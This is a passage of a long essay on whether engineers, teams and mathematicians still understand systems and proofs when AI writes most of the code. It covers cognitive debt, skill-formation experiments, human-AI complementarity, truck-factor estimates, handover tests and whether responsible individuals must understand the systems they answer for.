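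This is too strong as a general rule, because engineers routinely maintain programs they inherited from strangers. But the second group had very thorough documentation and still did worse than the compiler's builders. The case supports a weaker claim, that written records mainly help people who are willing to rebuild much of the theory for themselves.

### How much of the programming AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

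In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from below 1 percent in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4 on the company's own scale, a level at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it used its own models to rate who leads the work.

Neither figure measures how much Anthropic's engineers understand. An engineer can study every line Claude writes, or merge the code as soon as it passes its tests. If she merges it without studying it, the company may have no theory of the code to lose, because no person ever formed one.

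### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Software engineers have long used the term technical debt for the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, distinguishes it from two other debts, one in people's heads and one in the records they leave. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) summarises her model. The third column of the table applies the model to the DMS-100 telephone switch, using invented mishaps.

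| Debt | What is wrong | An example from the telephone switch |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The code is harder to change than it should be | The rules for old switchboards are scattered over dozens of files |
| Cognitive | People no longer share an understanding of the system | George retires, and nobody can say what an old exchange will do next |
| Intent | Nobody has recorded the goals and reasons | No document says why the switch supports equipment from 1894, so somebody deletes that code |

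Each debt needs a different remedy. Tidying the code doesn't help a programmer who doesn't know what it is for. Recording the reasons helps her only if she reads and understands them, and Naur would expect the record to leave out some of what George knew.

Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands its software and how well its work requires it to. By this definition, not understanding something isn't always a debt. If one developer doesn't understand the payment code but a colleague does, and everyone knows whom to ask, the team may have all the understanding it needs. A debt arises when the work requires understanding that nobody on the team has. A prototype that the company will throw away next week also requires less understanding than a system it will maintain for ten years.

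Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed what practitioners say about cognitive debt in 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by individual practitioners. The writers describe debt that builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, and becomes apparent when someone has to change, explain or repair the code. One writer says a fault that would take ten minutes to fix if someone understood the system can take four hours if no one does.

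The writers blame habits and working conditions as well as the tools. AI produces code faster than people can review it, so reviews become shallower, and developers under deadline benefit from accepting the code without studying it. Tavantzis and colleagues also suspect a feedback loop, in which developers who have lost track of their own system depend more and more on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, though they say nobody has tested this yet.

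The review shows what practitioners worry about, but not how common the problem is. Tavantzis and colleagues chose not to report frequencies because people who write about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical. The sources are also less independent than their number suggests. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey, who co-wrote the review, published a post that popularised the term. The review did exclude articles that only restated her position.

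### Testing developers without the AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, of 52 developers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

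The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percent, though they call it 17. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to the developers without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

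People can also understand their own code less well when they write it with AI, even just after handing it in. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes an experiment in which 69 people each did two programming tasks, one with AI and one without, and then answered questions about their code. They typically completed 84 percent of the task with AI and 35 percent without it. But AI cut the odds of a correct answer to 0.58 times what they were without it. Someone with a 90 percent chance of answering correctly without AI would have about an 84 percent chance with it. The loss was clear only for open questions, such as why the person had written something in a particular way. People also produced more code with AI, so they may have had more to explain.

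Two other experiments found no average loss of comprehension. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), programmers changed an existing codebase with or without the AI assistant Copilot. They worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores were about the same.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, had 21 students add a registration function to a web shop, which required changing at least five files in a codebase of more than 200. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. All of them then had to add a similar login function with no outside help. After each task, they sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about it. The average comprehension score was 0.59 out of 1 for the students who had used AI and 0.62 for the others.

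Alakmeh and colleagues think this average hides important differences. They sorted the students into three groups by how much they relied on AI. "Self-sufficient" students could understand the system, plan a change and carry it out themselves. "Understanding-gated" students could understand and plan but tended to need AI to write the code. "AI-steered" students also relied on AI to understand the system and plan the change.

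| Group | Students | Comprehension score | Finished the first task | Finished the second task, without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 0 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |

The low score of the AI-steered students is partly circular as evidence that relying on AI harms understanding, because Alakmeh and colleagues used the comprehension results, among other things, to decide which group a student belonged to. Three of the eight AI-steered students also had no access to AI during the first task, so using it in the experiment can't explain their scores. Perhaps years of relying on AI had weakened their skills, or perhaps weaker programmers rely on it more. Comparing the two randomly assigned halves avoids this problem, but with so few students the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

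The results of the second task show that finishing the first is weak evidence of understanding. Six students completed the registration function with AI, and only one of them could then build the login function alone. Of the four who had completed the first task without AI, two completed the second. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a related study in which people with only medium comprehension finished a task with AI, while comparable people without AI did not. A manager who judges developers' understanding by the features they deliver will therefore overestimate it.

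The experiments probably disagree in part because they gave people different things to learn. Shen and Tamkin's developers started with an unfamiliar tool and learned about it by making mistakes, which AI helped them avoid. Alakmeh and colleagues gave all their students a guide to the relevant files, so even those with AI could read about the system. But none of the experiments lasted more than a few hours, and both of these studies used a chat assistant, not an agent that does most of the work by itself. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since developers don't even have to work out what to ask, but they didn't test this.

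*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate performance while their ability to work without it stays the same or declines. The experiments are too small to show that ability is declining across a profession, and the larger-scale data that companies collect show what people do with AI, not what they learn.

### Using AI without losing the understanding

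Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and identified six ways of using it.

| What the developers did | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find errors or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
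| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The last three groups did about as well as the developers without AI, or better. The first and last groups both let the AI write their code, and the main difference was that the last group then asked about it. The last group had only two people, far too few to show that this works. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been more interested in Trio. Still, the table suggests that the amount of code AI writes matters less than what the developer does with it.

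Other researchers have built tools to encourage such habits. *AI Cosmos* (2026) presents a learning environment made of AI agents. Its users learned more in the short term than users of an ordinary assistant, by about half a standard deviation, but the confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 1.05, so the difference could be anything from slight to large. The advantage over a language model that acted as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites one 2025 study in which people who had used AI without restrictions did worse afterwards on their own, and another in which students with a structured AI tutor learned more.

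The practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend changes small enough to review in one sitting, notes on why the team chose a solution, and regular team walkthroughs of AI-written code. Some use a "comprehension gate", which requires a developer to explain a change before the team accepts it. One suggestion is to have an agent quiz the developer and block the change until she can answer. This is more promising than reading an explanation from the agent, because people tend to notice gaps in their understanding only when they try to explain something themselves. These recommendations so far rest on experience, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies of whether they work.

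### Who decides and who reads the code

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey from August and September 2026 that asked developers how they want to divide each of 19 tasks with an agent, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The table shows some of the answers from the 171 respondents who used agents.

| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
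|---|---|---|---|
| Make the final judgement that a change is ready | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Understand the subject area or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Split work into pieces that people can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Trace paths through the code and summarise how parts work | 7% | 23% | 70% |

The developers want to make the final decision themselves, and nearly all agree that people are accountable for an agent's mistakes. But most would have the agent do the tracing and summarising that help a developer learn how the code works. A developer who does this decides whether to release a change based on the agent's account. She may or may not test that account, just as the pilot may or may not test a recommended landing speed.

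Ververs and colleagues compared these answers with the writings of four prominent developers who had adopted agents by 2025. Those four split the work into pieces small enough to review themselves, a job that most of the 2026 respondents would share with the agent or leave to it. The difference may simply reflect agents' improvement at planning, but it also means that an agent now helps determine how much of its own work a person sees at once.

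The survey recorded respondents' preferences but didn't test what they understand. Ververs and colleagues found them through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and almost two thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages don't represent developers in general. The survey found that 58 percent of the agent users worry about becoming too reliant on AI tools, but 36 percent say they trust the tools more than themselves for many tasks.

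### Mathematics as human understanding

Developers need some understanding of their code partly because tests cover only some of the situations that will arise when a program runs. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of an argument, so mathematicians can be almost certain that a proof is correct without understanding it. They then have to decide whether they have lost anything by not understanding it.

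William Thurston, who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, thought mathematicians would lose the main thing if they had proofs but didn't understand why the theorems were true. In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treated proving theorems as just one part of the answer. He mentioned the four colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries look the same. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it.

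Thurston also described producing results faster than others could absorb them. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a dense conventional style. Within a few years, most other mathematicians had left the field. Some told him that people were advising each other to stay away because he was finishing off its open problems. He concluded that they had wanted to understand foliations, not just to have the answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain his way of thinking, and others went on to prove results that he had not.

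### A proof that no one person wrote

Well before AI, mathematicians had proofs that were too long for most of them to follow. One is the proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups. A group is a set of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, and they make up all other finite groups, roughly as prime numbers make up the whole numbers. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

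The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one case depended on a long manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that case in 2004, which added about 1,200 pages.

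This proof contains so much that it's hard to say who understands it. Many mathematicians understand the theorem well enough to use it. Far fewer grasp the overall strategy and how the main parts depend on each other, and even they rely on colleagues for many of the details. This resembles the imaginary telephone question that takes forty specialists to answer, except that here some people do have an overview.

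Zhu and colleagues suggest a practical test of collective understanding that doesn't require a group mind. The members' knowledge must be complementary, and they must be able to find and combine it, examine their disagreements and keep all this going as people leave. The specialists in finite simple groups have largely met the first three conditions. The fourth is the hardest because the people who know the proof best are growing old. This is one reason a few of them have spent decades writing a shorter, more unified version. The articles will outlast the people who know how they fit together, a problem Naur would recognise.

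### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker would have exposed the missing case at once, because it rejects any proof that leaves out a step. In Lean, a small core program checks each step against the rules of logic. If that program works correctly and nobody has added an extra assumption, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI wrote it.

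But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this can translate a theorem about differences into a formal statement that is true but means something else. A theorem's conditions can also contradict each other. If a theorem is about whole numbers that are both even and odd, any conclusion about them follows, and the checker will accept it.

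People therefore still have to understand the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than following the proof, although in advanced mathematics even the definitions can take years of study. A similar limit applies to software. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review says that he doesn't need to trust a language model's code because he can check it against a specification. That is reasonable as long as somebody understands the specification and it correctly describes what the software should do.

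The checker also doesn't show which ideas make a proof work, whether they would solve a different problem, or whether the result matters.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. One contains a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, cannot be zero. Another contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The Next Web reported that many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

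For the manuscripts with a Lean proof, readers can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one. For the others, somebody also has to check the argument. At a week per manuscript, which is optimistic for a difficult one, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read them all.

The Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for "a vision of science that centers human understanding", which Zhu and colleagues quote. A group of Fields medallists raised a related concern about AI and mathematics more generally. As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, treating mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI can put producing solutions ahead of developing human understanding, a concern that, like the Association's, applies even if the proofs are correct.

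Others see less of a conflict. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who lists his computer as a co-author, has complained for decades that his colleagues' preference for proofs by hand holds mathematics back. Mathematicians also routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't studied, as most people who use the classification of finite simple groups do. A correct proof that nobody understands is still useful to someone who wants to understand, because she knows the result is true and has an argument to analyze.

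Working with a proof checker can lead to understanding. In 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for help verifying a difficult theorem of his in Lean because he wasn't completely sure of the proof. Half a year later, with the hardest part done, he wrote that the work had shown him what made the argument succeed, which he had not understood when he first proved the theorem. But he learned this while he and others were translating the proof and discussing its details. If a model writes both the proof and the Lean version, nobody has to do that work, just as the developers who let AI write everything never had to deal with the errors.

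Zhu and colleagues want designers to plan from the start for people to understand what an AI discovers, for example by building a separate explanatory model or letting people work on the problem in parallel with the AI. They illustrate this with two hypothetical cases and don't claim to have shown that it works. Their proposal addresses the right problem, because an AI's discovery doesn't by itself give anyone an understanding of it.

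Readers of the 722 manuscripts can't ask the author what would happen if one of the assumptions were weaker, as Thurston's colleagues could, because OpenAI has not released the model. They can ask another model or work it out themselves, and those who do may come to understand the results very well. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that the greater danger is that they won't try, because a field may seem to have nothing left for them to do if a machine keeps producing the answers.

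## How to test where the understanding of a system lies

A company that runs AI-written code needs to know who could explain or repair it, and can find out without deciding whether a group or a machine has a mind. It can ask people new what-if questions about the system and have them diagnose a fault and make a change. These tasks draw on the abilities in Hills's list that are hardest to fake. The company can then repeat the tasks with a person, a tool or an agent removed. If the results get worse, they depended on whatever was removed, as Barbara's explanation of the Dutch roll depended on paper.

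Brett Wheeler, an independent researcher (not the philosopher who defended extended cognition), proposes similar evidence in *The Substrate Collapse* (2026). Someone who understands a program can predict what it will do with inputs she hasn't seen, find where a change belongs, tell essential from incidental behaviour, and work out the reason for a puzzling design decision. Wheeler points out that researchers can already measure how well one person understands a fragment of code, but have no continuous measure for a whole team and system. Tests like these only sample what a team understands at one moment.

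The conditions of a test matter as much as its questions, since an engineer may be able to find a fault only by using the system's logs. Zhu and colleagues recommend specifying the task, the tools people may use, the criteria for passing, who judges the result and what should trigger a new test.

### Twenty questions about a payment service

Suppose five people run the payment service of an online shop, and an AI agent wrote most of its code. An examiner prepares 20 what-if questions, such as what happens if a customer presses "Pay" again because the bank is slow to confirm. She can check the answers on a copy of the service. She tests the team without the agent, the agent without the team, and the two together.

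The team alone answers 6 questions and the agent alone answers 11. Both answer 4 of the same questions, so at least one of them can answer 6 + 11 − 4 = 13. Working together, they answer those 13 and 4 more, for a total of 17.

| Who can answer | Questions | Still answered without the agent | Still answered without the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of them alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the team | 2 | 2 | 0 |
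| Only the agent | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Only the two together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total answered | 17 | 6 | 11 |

The four extra answers depend on combining what the agent and the team know. For example, the agent might know how the code treats a repeated payment, while a team member knows that one bank confirms its payments in a batch overnight. Both facts are needed to work out what happens to a customer who presses the button twice at 11 p.m. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same point about classification tasks, where a person and an AI together may choose an answer that neither first proposed.

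The team and the agent answer 17 questions together. The team alone answers 6, a drop of 11, and the agent alone answers 11, a drop of 6. Both drops include the four questions that need the combination, and neither includes the four that either side could answer alone. The drops therefore don't measure each side's share of the understanding, even though they happen to add up to 17.

The examiner has to rule out other explanations for the extra answers. People remember questions they have already seen, so she needs several similar teams or several equally hard sets of questions. The team working alone should also get as much time as the joint session took. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate, because with 17 right, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent.

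She can use the same removals with the other tasks, for example by planting a fault that charges some customers twice or asking for refunds in a second currency. The results may differ, because someone can know why the service rejects repeated payments without knowing where in the code it does so.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

The invented team and agent do better together than either does alone, but combinations in experiments usually don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

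Two tasks from one study, which used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for both, show how much the outcome can vary.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the wider pattern in their data, although the pattern doesn't test this hypothesis directly. Human-AI combinations showed performance gains when people working alone did better than the AI, and losses when the AI alone did better.

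Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and find much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

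Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation between studies, which may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense if each side takes the parts it does better.

A person and a tool together can outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, with recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm. Those who also had a language model's help scored about 10 percent higher than people without the model or the model without people, whichever did better. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show that every participant gained.

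How much a person and an AI can gain by working together depends on how different they are. A mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) implies that the more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together can do better than either alone. When the overlap is large, a weak AI makes the person's results worse because she misuses its advice, and a very strong AI does better alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a related condition: the person and the AI must not make too many of the same errors. In tests on several forecasting benchmarks, current AI models did not naturally meet this condition.

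In the payment example, the team can answer six questions alone, and the agent misses two of them. If the agent could answer all six, the team would add only what it and the agent work out together.

### When a team only relays the answers

None of these scores measures what the people understood. Their accuracy on hotel reviews rose from 55 to 69 percent with AI, perhaps only because they accepted many of its verdicts. The AI alone was more accurate still, at 73 percent, but this doesn't mean that the people understood nothing about fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

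The payment team may likewise be passing on the agent's answers to the seven questions that only the agent can handle. Even on the four questions that need both the team and the agent, someone on the team might mention the bank's overnight batch and leave the reasoning to the agent.

To test whether the team understands the agent's answers or just relays them, the examiner can plant wrong ones. She checks that 20 new answers from the agent are correct, then changes ten so that they are plausible but wrong. If the team accepts nine of the ten correct answers but catches only three of the wrong ones, it is mostly relaying what the agent produces. Catching eight wrong answers is better, but a team that also rejects seven correct ones may just distrust everything, so the examiner has to count both kinds of mistake. She should also ask the team what is wrong with each answer it rejects, because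 it could catch about five of the wrong ones by tossing a coin.

The planted errors should concern questions that the team couldn't answer beforehand. Otherwise, catching them will only show what the team already knew. They should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because catching an obvious error, such as an answer in which the shop pays its customers, would reveal little.

Running the copy of the service is good practice, but a team could catch every error that way without understanding why the service behaves as it does. So after the joint session, the examiner takes away the copy and the agent and asks altered versions of the seven questions. If the team can now answer five, it has learned something from the agent, but if it can answer none, it was only relaying the agent's answers. The experiment in which students had to build a login function without AI followed much the same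 plan.

### How many people can leave

The examiner can remove people as well. If two members of the team understand refunds, losing one may make no difference, but losing both could be serious. So she would have to test combinations of absences, and a team of five has 31. Software engineers usually estimate the effect instead, using a measure called the truck factor, which is the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project is in serious trouble. In 1994, a post on the Python programming language's mailing list reported that businesses were reluctant to use Python because it depended so heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

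Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's code history, which records who changed each file. Every developer receives an authorship score for each file:

authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes she made to it, and AC is the number that other people made. A developer counts as an author if she scores at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file.

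Suppose Dana created the refunds file and changed it 10 times, Eli changed it 15 times and Farah 5 times. Dana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.64 − 0.321 × ln 21, or about 5.05. Eli scores about 4.86 and Farah about 3.07, so Dana and Eli are authors and Farah isn't. A program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

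Sixty-five percent of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of one or two. But the estimate can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 with its installation recipes and 2 without them.

Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether the results were right. Among the projects with a clear answer, developers from 84 percent agreed at least partly that the program had found their main developers, but developers from only 53 percent agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Many of the others said somebody else could take over, and two projects had already lost their main author and carried on. So authorship was a fairly good guide to who had done the work, but a weaker guide to whether the project could manage without them.

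*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examines real departures of developers and counts a project as surviving if it attracts new main developers. But a project can survive in this sense even if everyone who understood it has left, as long as the newcomers rebuild enough of that understanding.

### When an agent is the author

The truck factor estimate depends on people understanding the code they write, at least for a while. Wheeler argues that this no longer holds when AI writes the code. If an agent writes the refunds file and Dana merges it, the history may list Dana as the author whether she studied every line or none. He concludes that reweighting the history can't fix the truck factor, because the history doesn't record whether anyone studied the code.

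Cury and Avelino (2025) tried one such reweighting in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*. They used a related authorship score and simulated 24 projects in which developers received no credit for 39 percent of the lines they had added to some of their files. The truck factor changed in 87 of 120 cases and fell in 86 of them, typically by two developers. This shows that the measure is sensitive to who gets the credit, but not that the lower numbers are more accurate. A developer who questions an agent closely about its code may understand it well but would still lose credit under this method.

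The history also doesn't reliably show which code came from an agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that agents wrote 78.8 percent of the commits (saved sets of changes) in an average merged contribution that an agent had opened. It had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because Codex doesn't sign its commits. Users of other agents can often remove the signature. Horikawa, Li and colleagues tried to recognise agents' work without signatures in *Agent or Human?* (2026), using data from 1,226 projects. Only 33 percent of the commits that their most precise detector attributed to agents were labelled as agents' work. Some of the rest may also have come from agents, because the researchers had to label unsigned commits as human.

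Wheeler goes too far in calling the truck factor of AI-written code meaningless. If only Dana has touched the refunds file in three years, there is still reason to ask what happens when she leaves. But his argument is a good reason to test her colleagues' understanding instead of relying on the number. He has no data of his own, but others could check his prediction that teams with a healthy truck factor but poor results on comprehension tests will have trouble resolving incidents, and that the truck factor won't predict this trouble.

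### Testing a handover

A team can run such a test before anyone leaves. Zhu and colleagues describe a "tested handover", in which the people taking over a system must show that they can find and combine the relevant expertise, explain what it covers, apply it and identify the questions that remain open. Both sides record the gaps, fill them and update the documents. They repeat the exercise when members leave or when an assumption behind the system changes.

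To test this on the payment service, the new team could answer what-if questions and trace a planted fault while the old team watches without helping. If only the old team can answer a question, it still has to explain that part of the service to the new team. A test like this might have shown early that Naur's second group of compiler programmers didn't see how to use the compiler's structure.

Agents need a handover more often than people do. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that when an agent's session ends, no colleague is left to ask about the change. The examiner can give a new session only the code and the saved notes, then ask why the service waits 30 seconds before it retries a payment. If neither the new session nor anyone on the team can explain the wait, the reason is probably lost.

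Zhu and colleagues cite company products that already pass some information from agents to people. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, can transfer a customer's conversation, with its history, to an employee, but its documentation doesn't describe any check that the employee has understood the problem.

Passing a handover test doesn't prove that a team understands everything it may need to. Zhu and colleagues discuss tested handover only in a short extension of one of their hypothetical cases, and they warn that records of each person's competence can become intrusive. A useful study would compare teams that passed such a test with teams that only received the documents, to see which repair the next real fault faster.

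## Whether responsible individuals must understand the systems they answer for

A team can pass a handover test even if no member could answer all the questions alone. That may be enough for a shop that only wants its payment service to work. But if the service charges thousands of customers twice, someone has to explain why, perhaps in court. She would sound odd if she said that she had never understood the service but that her team and its software did. Many people therefore think that whoever is responsible for a system should understand it herself.

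### The argument for personal understanding

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone must answer for what a system does.
2. To answer for it, a person must be able to foresee roughly what it will do and explain what it has done.
3. She can't do this without understanding the system herself.
4. So the person who answers for a system must understand it herself.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's 2018 paper "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" offers philosophical support for this. It responds to a debate about autonomous weapons in which many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful control" but disagreed about what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians fails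 however closely somebody watches it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to appreciate both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The idea of tracing comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. A drunk driver may have no real control over his car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive home. In the same way, an engineer can be responsible for what a system does years after its release if she could have appreciated the danger when she released it.

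The tracing condition is weaker than the argument's conclusion, though. It requires understanding from only one of the people who share responsibility. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, but need not know how it works. A general who knows that a missile misses one time in ten and what stands near the target meets much of the condition without knowing any rocket engineering.

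### What answering for a system involves

A person can answer for a system by paying for the damage, explaining what happened, accepting blame or putting things right. Paying doesn't require understanding. Most countries make the company that runs a nuclear plant solely liable for the damage from an accident, according to *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), a report from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The company has to pay even if it had no way of understanding the part that failed.

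Individuals may need to answer for a system even when their company can pay for the harm it causes, because a company can't go to prison or feel ashamed. If only the company answers, each employee can also blame a colleague, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. This problem is a good reason to name responsible people, but they could divide the responsibility among themselves so that none of them has to answer for everything.

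The premise about foreseeing and explaining is true only if partial foresight and explanation are enough. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. They know from trials and long experience roughly how often it helps and what harm it can do, so a doctor can foresee the likely results and explain why she chose it. She can't explain why it helped one patient and not another, and she can predict its effects less reliably for a patient very unlike those in the trials. But we hold her responsible for deciding to prescribe lithium, not for how the drug works.

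If the premise means that only people who understand a system can be responsible for it, it also lets a director escape blame by never reading her engineers' reports. Zhu and colleagues point out that a lack of understanding doesn't necessarily remove responsibility when an organisation had an obligation to obtain the knowledge. So it makes more sense to treat understanding as a duty that someone accepts when she agrees to answer for a system, and we can blame her if she doesn't learn what the job requires. The argument then supports a requirement to understand, but how much depends on what she decides and how quickly.

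### Who can ask an expert, and who has no time to

People with responsibility nearly always rely on experts. A hospital director answers for operations she couldn't perform, and Hardwig's 99 physicists could not have published their result if each had insisted on checking everything. Experts can't pass on their understanding, but a director may need to know only the facts, such as whether a new procedure is safer than the old one.

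A responsible individual still has to be able to tell good advice from bad. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls a company with this ability an "intelligent customer". According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), a company that relies on outside designers must be one, with enough knowledge of the whole design to understand the designers' results and what they imply for the rest of the plant. An intelligent customer doesn't need to be able to do the designers' work, but can't just accept their word. This seems a reasonable amount of personal understanding to require for decisions that people make over weeks.

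People who may have only minutes to act need to understand the system themselves. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of factories and power plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But a person keeps a skill only by using it, so the operator gets worse at controlling the plant by hand while the automation runs it. When she has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, and she needs more skill than usual.

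She also knows less about the plant's present state. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer can't do this. She can't be expected to notice every fault either, because even a motivated person can't watch a display attentively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

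Bainbridge also saw that the early automated plants relied on the skill of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

This is the best support for the premise that people need their own understanding. Someone who must act before she can reach an expert has only what she knows and what her instruments show her. But this applies only to those who step in, not to everyone who answers for the system. A rule requiring the people who step in to understand the system won't achieve much by itself, since their employer also has to give them practice, for example in a simulator.

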